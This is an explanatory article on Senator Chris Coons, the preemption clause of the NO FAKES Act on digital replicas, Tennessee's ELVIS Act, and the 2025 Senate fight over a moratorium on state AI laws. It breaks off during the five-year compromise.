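# Chris Coons, the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and preemption in the NO FAKES Act

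## State rights over voice and likeness before 2025

Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, is the lead sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a federal right over digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-generated copies of a real person's voice or visual likeness. The bill would also displace some state laws on the subject. In July 2025, Coons and 98 other senators voted to remove a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) from a budget bill. Both measures involve preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. State law on the use of people's voices and faces goes back to the 1950s.

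Coons came to AI through intellectual property. Before politics he was an in-house lawyer for W.L. Gore & Associates, a Delaware materials company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' biography *Senator Chris Coons*. He has sat in the Senate since winning a special election in 2010 and serves on the Judiciary Committee, whose subcommittee on intellectual property handles copyright, patents and trademarks. He became the subcommittee's senior Democrat in 2019 (Office of Senator Thom Tillis, 2019) and its chair in February 2023, when *Chris Coons appointed chair of US Senate IP subcommittee*, in the trade publication Managing IP, called him a strong proponent of patent rights. He lost the chair when Republicans took the Senate majority in 2025, but he kept a seat on the subcommittee and also sits on the one for privacy and technology, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's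 *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress*. *Sen. Coons wins easy reelection, securing another 6 years in U.S. Senate* (Byrne, 2026) reported that he won another six-year term in November 2026.

At a 2023 hearing on AI and copyright, Coons asked whether the technology called for "whole new protections like a federal right of publicity". No such federal right existed at the time.

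### The right of publicity

The right of publicity lets people control the use of their name, image, likeness or voice under state law. A federal appeals court coined the phrase in 1953, in a case between two companies over the use of photographs. The right grew out of privacy law, but it mainly protects financial interests. If a company uses a celebrity's face in an advertisement without permission, the celebrity has lost a fee, whether or not the advertisement also caused distress.

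Each state decides whether to recognise a right over voice and likeness and how far it goes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) found that most states recognised the right through a statute, court decisions (common law) or both. Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina had neither. Colorado, Oregon and Coons's home state of Delaware had no statute, and it was unclear whether their courts would recognise the right without one.

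Some states don't recognise the right at all, and those that do differ in what it covers, whom it protects and how long it lasts. Indiana protects gestures and mannerisms. A court applying California law let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue over a robot in a blonde wig and a long gown, although the advertiser had used neither her name nor her picture. Arizona has a statute that protects soldiers, and Texas has one that protects the dead. In twenty-seven states the right continues after death. It lasts 20 years in Virginia, 100 in Indiana, and in Tennessee for as long as the heirs keep making commercial use of it. Rowe recounts in *The Wonder of Two* that Marilyn Monroe died in 1962 with ties to New York and California, neither of which then recognised a right after death, so a court held decades later that she had left her heirs no such right.

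Most of these laws covered only advertising, merchandise and other commercial uses, and their protection of voices was patchy. In the best-known voice case, Bette Midler sued Ford for running commercials with a singer who imitated her. The federal appeals court held that California's statute did not cover imitations, but it let her common-law claim proceed because Ford had deliberately imitated the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. This test did not protect unknown singers, or famous singers whose imitators were selling only a song.

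That mattered little when a convincing imitation required a skilled impersonator. By 2023, people with almost no expertise could make one with software. That April, a song called "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI-generated vocals in the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, drew more than fifteen million views on social media and six hundred thousand listens on Spotify. Neither artist knew about the song before its release.

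Existing laws did not clearly cover the song, which was not advertising anything. Copyright protects a recording or a composition but not a voice, and the federal Copyright Act expressly allows a new recording that merely imitates the sounds of an old one. A federal trademark claim would have required proof that listeners were likely to be confused about whether the artists were associated with the song or had approved it. Some state laws would not have helped either. Ohio's, for example, exempts musical works.

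Lawyers disagreed about how large the gap was. Jennifer Rothman, a University of Pennsylvania law professor and leading authority on the subject, told the U.S. Copyright Office that Drake and The Weeknd had "straightforward lawsuits" under state law, jurisdictional hurdles aside. The Office found state laws "both inconsistent and insufficient" and called for federal legislation. These views are more compatible than they sound. A star with ties to a state whose courts protect famous voices probably had a claim in 2023, while a session singer in Maryland may well have had none. The Office's complaint was that the remedy depended on where a person lived or where the copying happened.

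### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee, home of the Nashville recording industry, acted first. Its earlier law on the subject grew out of a dispute over pewter statuettes of Elvis Presley, in which a federal appeals court ruled in 1980 that his right of publicity had ended with his death. The legislature reversed that outcome with the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984, which gave every individual an inheritable property right in their name, photograph and likeness. *Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections* (Fowler and Fowler) recounts this history in detail. The 1984 act did not cover a person's voice.

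Governor Bill Lee signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, on 21 March 2024, after unanimous votes in both houses. It took effect on 1 July 2024. The text, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), runs to three pages and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". It adds "voice" to the protected property and defines it as an identifiable sound attributable to a particular individual, whether the sound contains the person's actual voice or "a simulation". It then sets out three grounds for a lawsuit:

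- **Advertising.** A person is liable for knowingly using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent to advertise, sell or raise funds. Apart from the voice, this is roughly the ground that the 1984 law covered.
- **Publication.** A person is liable for publishing, performing, distributing or otherwise making available someone's voice or likeness, knowing that the individual did not authorise the use. No commercial purpose is necessary. This is the clause that would catch a song like "Heart on My Sleeve".
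- **Tools.** A person is liable for making available an algorithm, software or other technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness, again with knowledge that the individual did not authorise making it available.

The tools clause was new. Its wording easily fits a voice model built to sound like one named singer, but fits much less well a general voice generator that can imitate thousands of people and also read out a textbook. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that courts had yet to interpret "primary purpose or function", and advised AI companies to make a tool's permissible purpose clear in their contracts and marketing.

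Under Tennessee's law, the individual can sue, and so can a record company that holds an exclusive contract to record the artist or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. Parents or guardians can consent on behalf of minors, and executors or heirs can consent on behalf of the dead. Protection lasts ten years after death and then lapses only if the heirs make no commercial use of the person's identity for two years. Continued sale of a recording counts as use, so protection may never lapse for a singer whose records stay on the market. A court can order an infringer to stop and award the claimant damages and the infringer's profits. Al-Sibai, in *Experts Slam Tennessee's New Law Banning AI Impersonations*, reported a $50,000 penalty for each unauthorised cloning service, but the enacted text has no such penalty.

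The exceptions cover news, public affairs and sports broadcasts; comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody; fleeting or incidental uses; and advertisements for any exempt work. Films and other audiovisual works may portray a real person as themselves, unless the work intentionally gives the false impression that it is an authentic recording of that person. Each exception applies only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment".

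That condition drew much of the criticism. The 1984 law had exempted news and sports without qualification. Rothman (2024), in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, objected that the new law extended liability to news reporting, documentaries, films and books while cutting back the exemptions that would have protected them. The Constitution protects speech whether or not a Tennessee statute mentions it, so an exception limited to constitutionally protected speech adds very little. A publisher unsure whether a use is lawful must wait for a court to decide the constitutional question.

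Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, criticised the breadth of the publication clause, pointing out in a Billboard interview republished by Radio X that it is not limited to AI or deception. The clause seems to cover the singer in a convincing Elvis tribute band, as well as someone who sends a friend an unflattering photograph of Presley knowing that the estate dislikes it. Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, raised a similar concern for the film industry. Al-Sibai reported that he told a Nashville television station the bill would "absolutely chill" films and television programmes about real people.

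Supporters first pointed to the harm to musicians. The Office of the Governor of Tennessee's *PHOTOS* (2024), which announced the signing, described musicians who faced the "theft of their integrity, identity, and humanity" and cited more than 61,000 Tennessee jobs that depend on music. On free speech, Fowler and Fowler answered that the First Amendment condition makes courts examine a work as a whole before deciding whether the Constitution protects it. (Sarah Fowler is a lawyer at the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, which backed the act, though the article is a personal one.) When the U.S. Copyright Office asked about a federal law, recording-industry groups made a fuller version of this argument. They opposed any blanket exemption for expressive works, such as songs and films, and wanted courts to weigh each case on its facts. The Office largely agreed. "Heart on My Sleeve" was an expressive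 work, so an exemption for all songs would have covered it.

The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. The publication clause covers a great deal that has nothing to do with voice cloning, and the knowledge requirement does not help a tribute band that knows it has no permission. (The definition of voice as a sound "in a medium" might give a live band an argument, but a weak one.) But the supporters are right that a fixed list of safe categories would also protect some of the conduct that prompted the law. How much harm the breadth does depends on judges, and IP Law Group's *From Graceland to Capitol Hill* found no judicial opinions on the act by its first anniversary. The law firm Manatt, in *Tennessee's ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals' Voices*, expected defendants to have strong defences, but these may be of little help to a small band or a documentary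 maker who has to pay a lawyer to raise them.

### Three forms of preemption

Rothman expected the rush of state bills to strengthen the case for a single federal law that would preempt them. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also specify which state laws a statute preempts.

The right to control a dead person's likeness lasts 100 years in Indiana and 20 in Virginia, and does not exist in Alaska. If Congress set a federal term of 50 years, it could make that term a minimum that states may exceed, or use it to replace whatever rules the states had. Congress could also forbid states to enforce their own rules without creating a federal right.

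| State | State law today | Federal minimum | Federal replacement | Ban with no federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 100 years | 100 years | 50 years | No protection |
| Virginia | 20 years | 50 years | 50 years | No protection |
| Alaska | None | 50 years | 50 years | No protection |

A federal minimum, or floor, takes nothing away from people who already hold the right. SAG-AFTRA and Warner Music Group argued for one. But under a floor, a company operating nationwide must still track every state law that goes further. The Motion Picture Association and the Digital Media Association, a trade group for streaming services, therefore wanted federal law to replace state law with one standard. Replacement helps people in Alaska and Virginia but hurts people in Indiana, and how much it hurts them depends on how generous the federal right is.

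The U.S. Copyright Office recommended against replacing state law with a federal right, because states had developed their law over decades and people had come to rely on it. The Office preferred a federal right that would supplement state law, much as federal trademark law operates alongside state rules on unfair competition. It also warned that displacing only some state laws, usually through a savings clause that lists the laws left in force, invites litigation over which ones survive. Such disputes had already arisen under the Copyright Act. Federal judges in California cases twice refused to hold that the Act preempted claims over imitated voices, while a federal court in Michigan held that it did preempt a band's claim over the imitation of its sound in a video game.

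All of the Office's options included a new federal right. The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, began as a ban on state laws with no federal rule to replace them. A singer in Tennessee whose state claim was barred by such a ban would get no federal claim in return.

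## How the NO FAKES Act came to preempt some state laws, 2023 to April 2025

Coons wrote the NO FAKES Act with Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Thom Tillis of North Carolina and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. Their first draft, in October 2023, did not preempt state law. The bill they introduced in July 2024 would have preempted new state claims over replicas in songs, films and other expressive works, but preserved most older ones. The April 2025 version kept that arrangement and tightened one part of it.

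### What the bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (S. 1367) covers only newly created replicas that are readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or likeness. The replica must be of a performance the person never gave, or of a real one whose "fundamental character" someone has materially altered. Sampling, remixing and remastering aren't covered if the copyright holder permits them.

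Every individual would hold a federal right to authorise replicas of themselves. Living people could license this right but not sell it outright. A licence would last at most ten years for an adult and five for a minor, unless a union agreement on digital replicas governed it. After death, the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they kept using the person's voice or likeness publicly.

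The bill makes people liable for releasing an unauthorised replica to the public, or for distributing a product or service built or marketed mainly to copy specifically identified individuals without permission. A defendant is liable only if they know that the replica or tool is unauthorised, or deliberately avoid finding out. Individuals owe at least $5,000 per work and most companies at least $25,000. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue alongside the artist.

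Online platforms are liable only if they receive a valid notice or a court order and fail to remove the material "as soon as is technically and practically feasible". Sites built around user uploads must also take down later copies that match the original's digital fingerprint, an electronic label unique to that file. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply risks statutory damages of up to $750,000 per work.

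The bill excludes news and sports coverage, documentaries and biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. A documentary loses its protection if the replica creates a false impression that the person took part. None of the exclusions covers sexually explicit replicas. Most of them don't depend on the First Amendment, whereas Tennessee's exceptions apply only as far as the First Amendment protects the use. A film-maker could therefore be exempt under the federal act and still have to argue a constitutional defence in Tennessee.

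### The 2023 draft and the hearing

The sponsors released their discussion draft on 12 October 2023, according to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis announce draft of bill* (2023). The draft, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2023* (2023), would not have preempted state laws. Under its "Preemption" clause, the act could not "limit any right an individual may have under any other law" against unauthorised use of their image, voice or likeness. The act would have set a federal minimum, and because the clause had no cut-off date, states could have added stronger protections at any time.

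Coons chaired a hearing on the draft on 30 April 2024. In his opening remarks, reproduced in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), he listed five issues that had dominated the feedback. One was "whether our bill should have preemptive impact over similar state laws", on which he stated no preference. His complaint about state publicity laws was that many focused on celebrities and left "ordinary people without a remedy". This is a good reason to create a federal right, but a federal minimum that let states offer stronger protection would also have addressed it.

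Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association told the senators that the draft had "essentially a no preemption provision" and should have the opposite. Three weeks later, he gave his reasons in *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis* (Sheffner, 2024). Studios distribute their films in all fifty states. New York, Louisiana and Tennessee had recently passed laws on digital replicas in expressive works, and no court had interpreted them. Courts also disagreed about how to weigh publicity claims against free speech. A studio planning a film about real people could not be sure which scenes were lawful everywhere, and might avoid lawful ones.

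Sheffner asked Congress to preempt existing and future state laws, but only for expressive works. He saw no compelling need to preempt ordinary state claims over advertisements and merchandise.

He was right that the tests conflicted; the U.S. Copyright Office also counted at least five in use across the country. His evidence of an actual burden was weaker. He knew of no lawsuit under the replica provisions in New York or Louisiana, although New York's dated from 2020. Studios may have cut scenes out of caution, which court records would not show.

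Sheffner also wrote that every witness who addressed preemption had supported a preemption clause, which overstated how firmly they agreed. He counted Robert Kyncl, the chief executive of Warner Music Group, who had told the senators that fighting unauthorised content state by state was "untenable". But Kyncl had also praised the ELVIS Act, and his company favoured a federal floor, which would let states offer stronger protection. A federal right with a takedown system would have met his complaint without displacing state laws.

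Coons asked Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, whether the bill should preempt state laws broadly or only those on unauthorised digital replicas. Ramsey called preemption "a great idea" because claimants were shopping for the most favourable state, but she did not choose between the two options.

The Copyright Office, by contrast, preferred a federal right that would supplement state law. It published its report on 31 July 2024, the day the sponsors introduced their bill. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas* reports that the Office had once favoured a broader federal right of publicity to deal with conflicting state laws, but had come to worry about unsettling those laws.

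That worry supports keeping existing state laws much more than it supports allowing new ones, since nobody yet relies on a law that a state has not passed. The better argument for leaving states free to legislate is that they can act while Congress is still deciding. The ELVIS Act was in force before the sponsors introduced the NO FAKES Act. If a new kind of cloning tool fell outside a federal definition, a state could respond without waiting for Congress to amend the statute.

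### The cut-off date

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2024* (2024), numbered S. 4875, would preempt state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but a savings clause exempted those "in existence as of January 2, 2025". The sponsors introduced the bill five months before that date, so a state that moved quickly could still pass a law that would escape preemption.

The law professor Justin Hughes, in *NO FAKES Act*, noted that the spared laws would include new ones due to take effect on 1 January in California, New York and Illinois. The drafters may have set the cut-off one day later to spare those laws, though Hughes does not say so, and the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act section by section* (2024) repeats the date without explaining it.

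The sponsors introduced the next version on 9 April 2025 and kept the same cutoff date. That date had already gone by, so states could no longer avoid preemption by passing laws before it. The new version also applied the cutoff to state claims over tools that make replicas, which the 2024 bill had exempted regardless of date.

| State claims | October 2023 draft | July 2024 bill | April 2025 bill |
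|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas in expressive works, existing on 2 January 2025 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Replicas in expressive works, created later | Kept | Displaced, with exceptions | Displaced, with exceptions |
| Statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas | Kept | Kept, whatever their date | Kept, whatever their date |
| Tools that can make replicas | Kept | Kept, whatever their date | Expressly kept only if existing on 2 January 2025 |

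The 2024 bill had no separate federal claim for distributing a cloning tool. It offered most toolmakers a safe harbour from liability for what their users did. Hughes criticised the safe harbour because it did not require toolmakers to build in safeguards, though a state could have imposed them under the 2024 text. The 2025 bill added a federal claim against toolmakers, but only for tools aimed at specifically identified people, and it no longer guaranteed that new state claims would survive preemption.

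### The 2025 clause, part by part

The general rule in S. 1367 preempts any state "cause of action" (a legal ground for a lawsuit) that protects people's rights over their voice and likeness against digital replicas in expressive works. The rule does not cover claims over a human impersonator, whose voice is not computer-generated, or a crude cartoon, which is not highly realistic. A claim over a face on a lunchbox probably survives too, because Sheffner and the other witnesses did not mean merchandise when they referred to expressive works.

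However, the bill does not define "expressive work". Songs and films plainly qualify, but one could reasonably argue either way about a music video that a drinks company pays for and that shows the company's product in every shot.

The rule also covers only causes of action. It does not mention criminal penalties or duties to label AI-generated material, so there is a good argument that state laws imposing them would survive. New York later passed a law requiring disclosure of "synthetic performers", which are computer-made and not recognisable as any real person. Byte Back (2026) described the law's interaction with the federal bill as unsettled. But preemption is hard to argue, because a performer who resembles no identifiable person is not a digital replica under the bill.

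The savings clause lists claims that survive even if the general rule would preempt them. The first category is claims under state statutes or common law in existence on 2 January 2025 "regarding a digital replica". This probably includes claims under older publicity laws that also apply to replicas. A defendant might argue that it covers only laws written specifically about replicas, but the next category is limited to statutes "specifically regulating" certain replicas, which suggests the drafters would have used similar wording in the first category if they had wanted the same limit.

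The phrase "in existence" is harder to interpret. Suppose a court in Delaware, which had no publicity statute in 2024, recognised the right for the first time in 2027. A singer could argue that the court had merely declared what the common law already was, while a defendant could answer that no such claim existed on the cut-off date. A statute signed in 2024 but effective from mid-2025 raises a similar question, because the law existed on 2 January but no one could yet sue under it.

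The second category covers state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, but not common-law claims. It has no cut-off date, so states can keep passing these laws. The bill does not define "election-related". A statute on fake recordings of candidates clearly fits, and one on replicas of singers endorsing a candidate probably does too, if the legislature wrote it for elections.

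The last category covers claims over products or services "capable of producing" replicas, and is now limited to claims that existed on 2 January 2025. This limit does not automatically displace every later law on tools. A voice generator is not itself an expressive work, so a state could argue that the general rule never covered claims against its maker. The toolmaker would reply that Congress had no reason to spare older claims unless the rule would have displaced them. Both arguments are reasonable, and a state considering a new law on cloning tools could not know which would win.

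### A cloned singer in Nashville

If the 2025 bill had taken effect, a Nashville singer would have a federal claim against a man in Maryland who released a song in a clone of her voice, knowing that she had not agreed. She could also send takedown notices to the platforms that carried the song.

She also keeps her claim under the ELVIS Act, because its ban on publishing a person's voice without authorisation was in force before the cut-off. The 2026 version of the bill keeps the same date, and Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, gives the ELVIS Act as its example of a state law that version would spare. According to Byte Back, the ELVIS Act would likely survive. Hughes compares the result to trademark law, where state and federal claims overlap but remain distinct.

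For an ordinary clone of a living singer, the second claim may not add much. It matters more where the federal act does not apply. If the man called his song a parody, the federal exclusion might protect him, while in Tennessee he would have to show that the First Amendment did. The second claim also matters for singers who have died. Elvis Presley died in 1977, so the first ten-year federal term would have ended in 1987. The bill extends the right to people who died before its enactment, but it provides no way to renew a term that ran out decades earlier. His estate might therefore have no federal right, and would have good reason to want the Tennessee one.

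Suppose Maryland, which had no right of publicity in 2024, copied the ELVIS Act word for word in 2026, and the singer sued there under the new statute. The federal act would displace her state claim, because the claim concerns a digital replica in an expressive work and the statute did not exist on 2 January 2025. She would still have her federal claim.

She could lose both if a federal exclusion covered the replica, for instance in a biographical film. Her lawyer might argue that because "the rights established under this Act" are what preempt state claims, nothing preempts hers where the act gives her no right. But the clause covers "any cause of action" of the relevant kind, which favours the film-maker.

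The case is simpler if a car dealer uses the cloned voice in a radio commercial, because a commercial is not an expressive work in the ordinary sense. Her Tennessee claim survives, and so would a claim under the new Maryland statute. She can also bring the federal claim, because the federal right is not limited to expressive works.

Tennessee might also want to amend the ELVIS Act, and S. 1367 has no provision on later amendments to the laws it spares. If "in existence" describes the statute, the amended ELVIS Act could perhaps keep its protection, because the act existed on the cut-off date. If it describes the cause of action, only the claims available on that date are protected. The second reading fits the purpose of a cut-off better, since under the first a state with any old publicity law could add anything to it.

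Even on that reading, some amendments seem safe from preemption. If Tennessee narrowed the publication clause to exclude tribute bands, what remained would still be part of the old claim. A new ground for suing over the cloning of someone's gestures would probably be preempted in a case about a film. A court could go either way on higher damages for an existing claim. Tennessee legislators repairing the act's wording would have to consider whether a substantial rewrite might lose them the exemption.

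### The patchwork that remains

Jennifer Rothman, a publicity-rights scholar, objected that the bill did too little to simplify the law. In *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate* (2024), she called the preemption clause "disappointingly limited" and cited the ELVIS Act as one of the conflicting laws that a broader clause could have addressed. She made a similar complaint about the 2025 text in *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), describing the result as another layer in an "identity thicket".

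Besides the cost of checking many state laws, Rothman is concerned that different parties could hold the federal right and a state publicity right in the same voice. For example, a young singer might license her digital replicas to one company for ten years while another company claimed her publicity rights under an earlier state-law contract. Rothman pointed out that the 2024 bill did not settle which company would prevail, and the 2025 bill has no rule for it either.

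The objection is correct on the facts. The laws that Sheffner and Hughes listed come from New York, Louisiana, Tennessee, California and Illinois, which include the main centres of American film and music. A studio releasing a film nationally would still have to satisfy all of these laws. The clause would block new state laws, except those on elections and sexual material, but would leave existing ones in place. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill, Senator Amy Klobuchar's *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn, and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act* said it would "largely preempt" state laws, which is much truer of future laws than of existing ones.

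The sponsors gave no reason for accepting this in their summary or press release. The most likely explanation is a bargain. Hughes reports that Senate staff worked through a long series of drafts with the recording industry, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Motion Picture Association. The union wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, while the studios wanted it to displace existing state laws. Under the final clause, performers kept the state claims they already had and studios got protection from most new ones. All three groups backed the 2024 bill. Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, would also have had trouble defending a bill that displaced the ELVIS Act a few months after the state legislature passed it unanimously.

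There is a fair argument for exempting the older state laws, since preempting them would have replaced existing claims in Tennessee with a federal right that has wider exclusions. The fixed cutoff date is harder to defend. It leaves a singer in Nashville with two claims over a cloned song and a singer in Baltimore with one, and Maryland could not add a second claim by passing its own law.

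## The ten-year moratorium and Coons's vote, May to July 2025

About a month after Coons and his colleagues reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. The Senate rewrote the moratorium, then removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Coons voted to remove it and appears not to have explained his vote publicly.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a Senate procedure that lets tax and spending bills pass by simple majority, so they could pass the moratorium without Democratic votes if it met the procedure's rules. The moratorium went through three main versions, which would have treated Tennessee's ELVIS Act differently.

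| Version | Length | States affected | Likely effect on the ELVIS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| House text, May | Ten years | All | Uncertain, with the clause on cloning tools most at risk |
| Senate text, June | Ten years | Those that took new broadband money | None if Tennessee refused the money; otherwise uncertain |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, 29 June | Five years | Those that took new broadband money | Most of it probably safe, but the clause on tools still at risk |

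### The House ban

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the first version of the moratorium in mid-May. It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", meaning software whose scores or recommendations guide or replace human decisions. States could still have passed such laws, but would have had little reason to.

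Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, led the Senate opposition to the moratorium. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed dozens of laws at risk, including Colorado's rules against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, bans on rent-setting algorithms, and civil penalties for deepfakes in political advertisements. It also listed the parts of seventeen states' privacy laws that let consumers opt out of automated profiling. One of those states was Delaware, which Coons represents, so on Cantwell's reading the moratorium covered part of his own state's privacy law.

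The House text exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. According to Cantwell's summary, it also left criminal penalties for spreading deepfakes in force but blocked laws that let victims sue. The exception for criminal penalties would not have helped a singer, whose main remedy under the ELVIS Act is a lawsuit.

The act's survival therefore depended largely on whether it counted as a general law. Cantwell thought the ban could displace it, along with newer laws in Illinois and Utah, because such laws "specifically call out AI". That is true of the Illinois and Utah laws, which refer to generative AI, but the ELVIS Act never mentions artificial intelligence. Tennessee could have argued that the act protects a person's voice against any imitator, human or machine.

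That argument works well for the advertising claim, most of which dates from 1984. It also works for the claim over publishing someone's voice, partly because that clause is so broad that critics had attacked it for covering tribute bands. Tennessee would have had the most trouble defending the clause on tools, because it applies to people who supply algorithms and software.

The House passed the budget bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, with the ban intact, as Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) reported.

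### The hearing of 21 May

The day before the House vote, Blackburn chaired a Senate hearing on deepfakes that dealt mostly with the NO FAKES Act. The country singer Martina McBride, the head of the recording industry's trade association, and YouTube's head of music policy spoke for the bill and did not discuss the moratorium. The other two witnesses objected to the moratorium.

Christen Price, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, told the senators that the moratorium "creates a disincentive for AI companies to put safety first". Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports called it "the wrong idea" and said states had led the way on AI harms. His organisation had tested six voice-cloning services, and four had no reasonable technical safeguard to confirm the speaker's consent; customers only had to tick a box. Federal law gave the speaker no general claim against such a service,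 but Tennessee's clause on tools might have given one.

Klobuchar, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, objected on tactical grounds, arguing that Congress acts faster when people want to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2025). A moratorium would remove that pressure. Testimony from the YouTube executive Suzana Carlos supports this argument. She praised the NO FAKES Act for "supplanting the need for a patchwork of inconsistent legal frameworks", although the bill would leave most existing state laws on replicas in place. If a moratorium had already suspended those laws, YouTube would have had less to gain from a federal bill that also imposed takedown duties on it.

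Blackburn then brought up the ELVIS Act, which she called a "first generation" of her own federal bill. She said Congress could not call for a moratorium on such laws "until we pass something that is federally preemptive". Klobuchar called this an "excellent statement". Blackburn wanted Congress to enact federal protections before it took state ones away, but she was not objecting to preemption itself.

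Coons spoke three times and did not mention the moratorium. In his opening remarks he thanked supporters of the NO FAKES Act and asked what the bill still needed. He later asked McBride and Mitch Glazier of the recording industry why the bill mattered, and asked Carlos how to persuade Meta and TikTok to back it. In a second round of questions he asked Price why the country still needed the NO FAKES Act after the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on non-consensual intimate images that Trump had signed that week.

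His silence at the hearing is weak evidence of anything. Senators were moving between several committees that afternoon, and Blackburn said Coons was on his way just before she made her remark. He probably missed both that remark and Klobuchar's exchange with Price. He could have raised the subject afterwards, but he spent his time on his bill, which the hearing was about.

### Broadband money in the Senate

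The House ban was vulnerable in the Senate under the Byrd Rule, which lets senators remove parts of a reconciliation bill that have no real effect on the budget. A ban on enforcing state laws does not by itself spend or raise money.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal grants. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, his 5 June text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which pays states to extend internet access. States that wanted the new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Axios (2025) reported that by 23 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had approved a version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause".

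In principle, Tennessee could now protect the ELVIS Act by refusing the money, but opponents doubted that states would have a free choice. Cantwell said the condition put the whole programme's funding at risk, about $42 billion, and not just the new $500 million.

The later compromise text partly supports her. It kept the grant condition, applying the pause only to states that received some of the new money. But if such a state broke the pause, federal officials could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to it, a phrase not limited to the new money. A state that took a small grant could therefore have put a much larger one at risk. The wording appears to protect states that took no new money, although Cantwell feared that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would force states to accept it.

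Cantwell and Blackburn argued against the moratorium together at an online event on 18 June, with the attorneys general of their two states. In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), Blackburn said a moratorium would stop Tennessee from carrying out the ELVIS Act. But Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, thought the exceptions gave him an argument for enforcing traditional consumer laws. He expected technology companies to respond that the moratorium covered any product with an AI component, so even if the state won, it would have to fight over the moratorium before it could address the harm.

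### The patchwork argument and the missing federal rule

Supporters of the moratorium wanted to spare AI companies from conflicting state rules. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology policy think tank, argued in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) that the United States was racing China and should not hold its companies back with a patchwork of state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed it.

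The Senate's vote left a growing patchwork of state AI laws in force. Reason counted nearly 100 of them, along with nearly 1,000 further proposals. A company that offers one model nationwide may have to meet the strictest state's rules everywhere or build different versions for different states. This is a serious burden when states regulate how developers design and test their models.

But the moratorium covered much more than that. According to Cantwell, it would have stopped states from enforcing rules on the AI their own agencies bought, though such rules don't put a developer in breach of another state's law. It also isn't obvious how a Tennessee singer's claim over a cloned song would slow American companies in a race with China.

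Opponents objected mainly that Congress was offering nothing in return. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group, led more than 140 organisations in a letter warning that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control". In another letter, reported in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, state legislators from all fifty states complained that the federal government had long failed to act on privacy and social media. Nick Brown, Washington's attorney general, accepted that Congress could preempt state AI laws, but said at the June event that it shouldn't "when there's no other protections at the federal level".

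This was the stronger argument, at least against a ten-year ban. The moratorium set no deadline for Congress to write a single national standard, and companies that already had relief from state laws would have had less reason to help pass one. That weakens the reply supporters could make, that a pause would give Congress time to write the standard.

Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines. Seventeen Republican governors and forty state attorneys general objected, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the threat to popular internet grants.

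### The five-year compromise

On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt several kinds of state law. Blackburn had said in May that a federal law must come before any pause, and the NO FAKES Act had still not passed. The agreement was therefore consistent with her position only if the exemptions protected the ELVIS Act.

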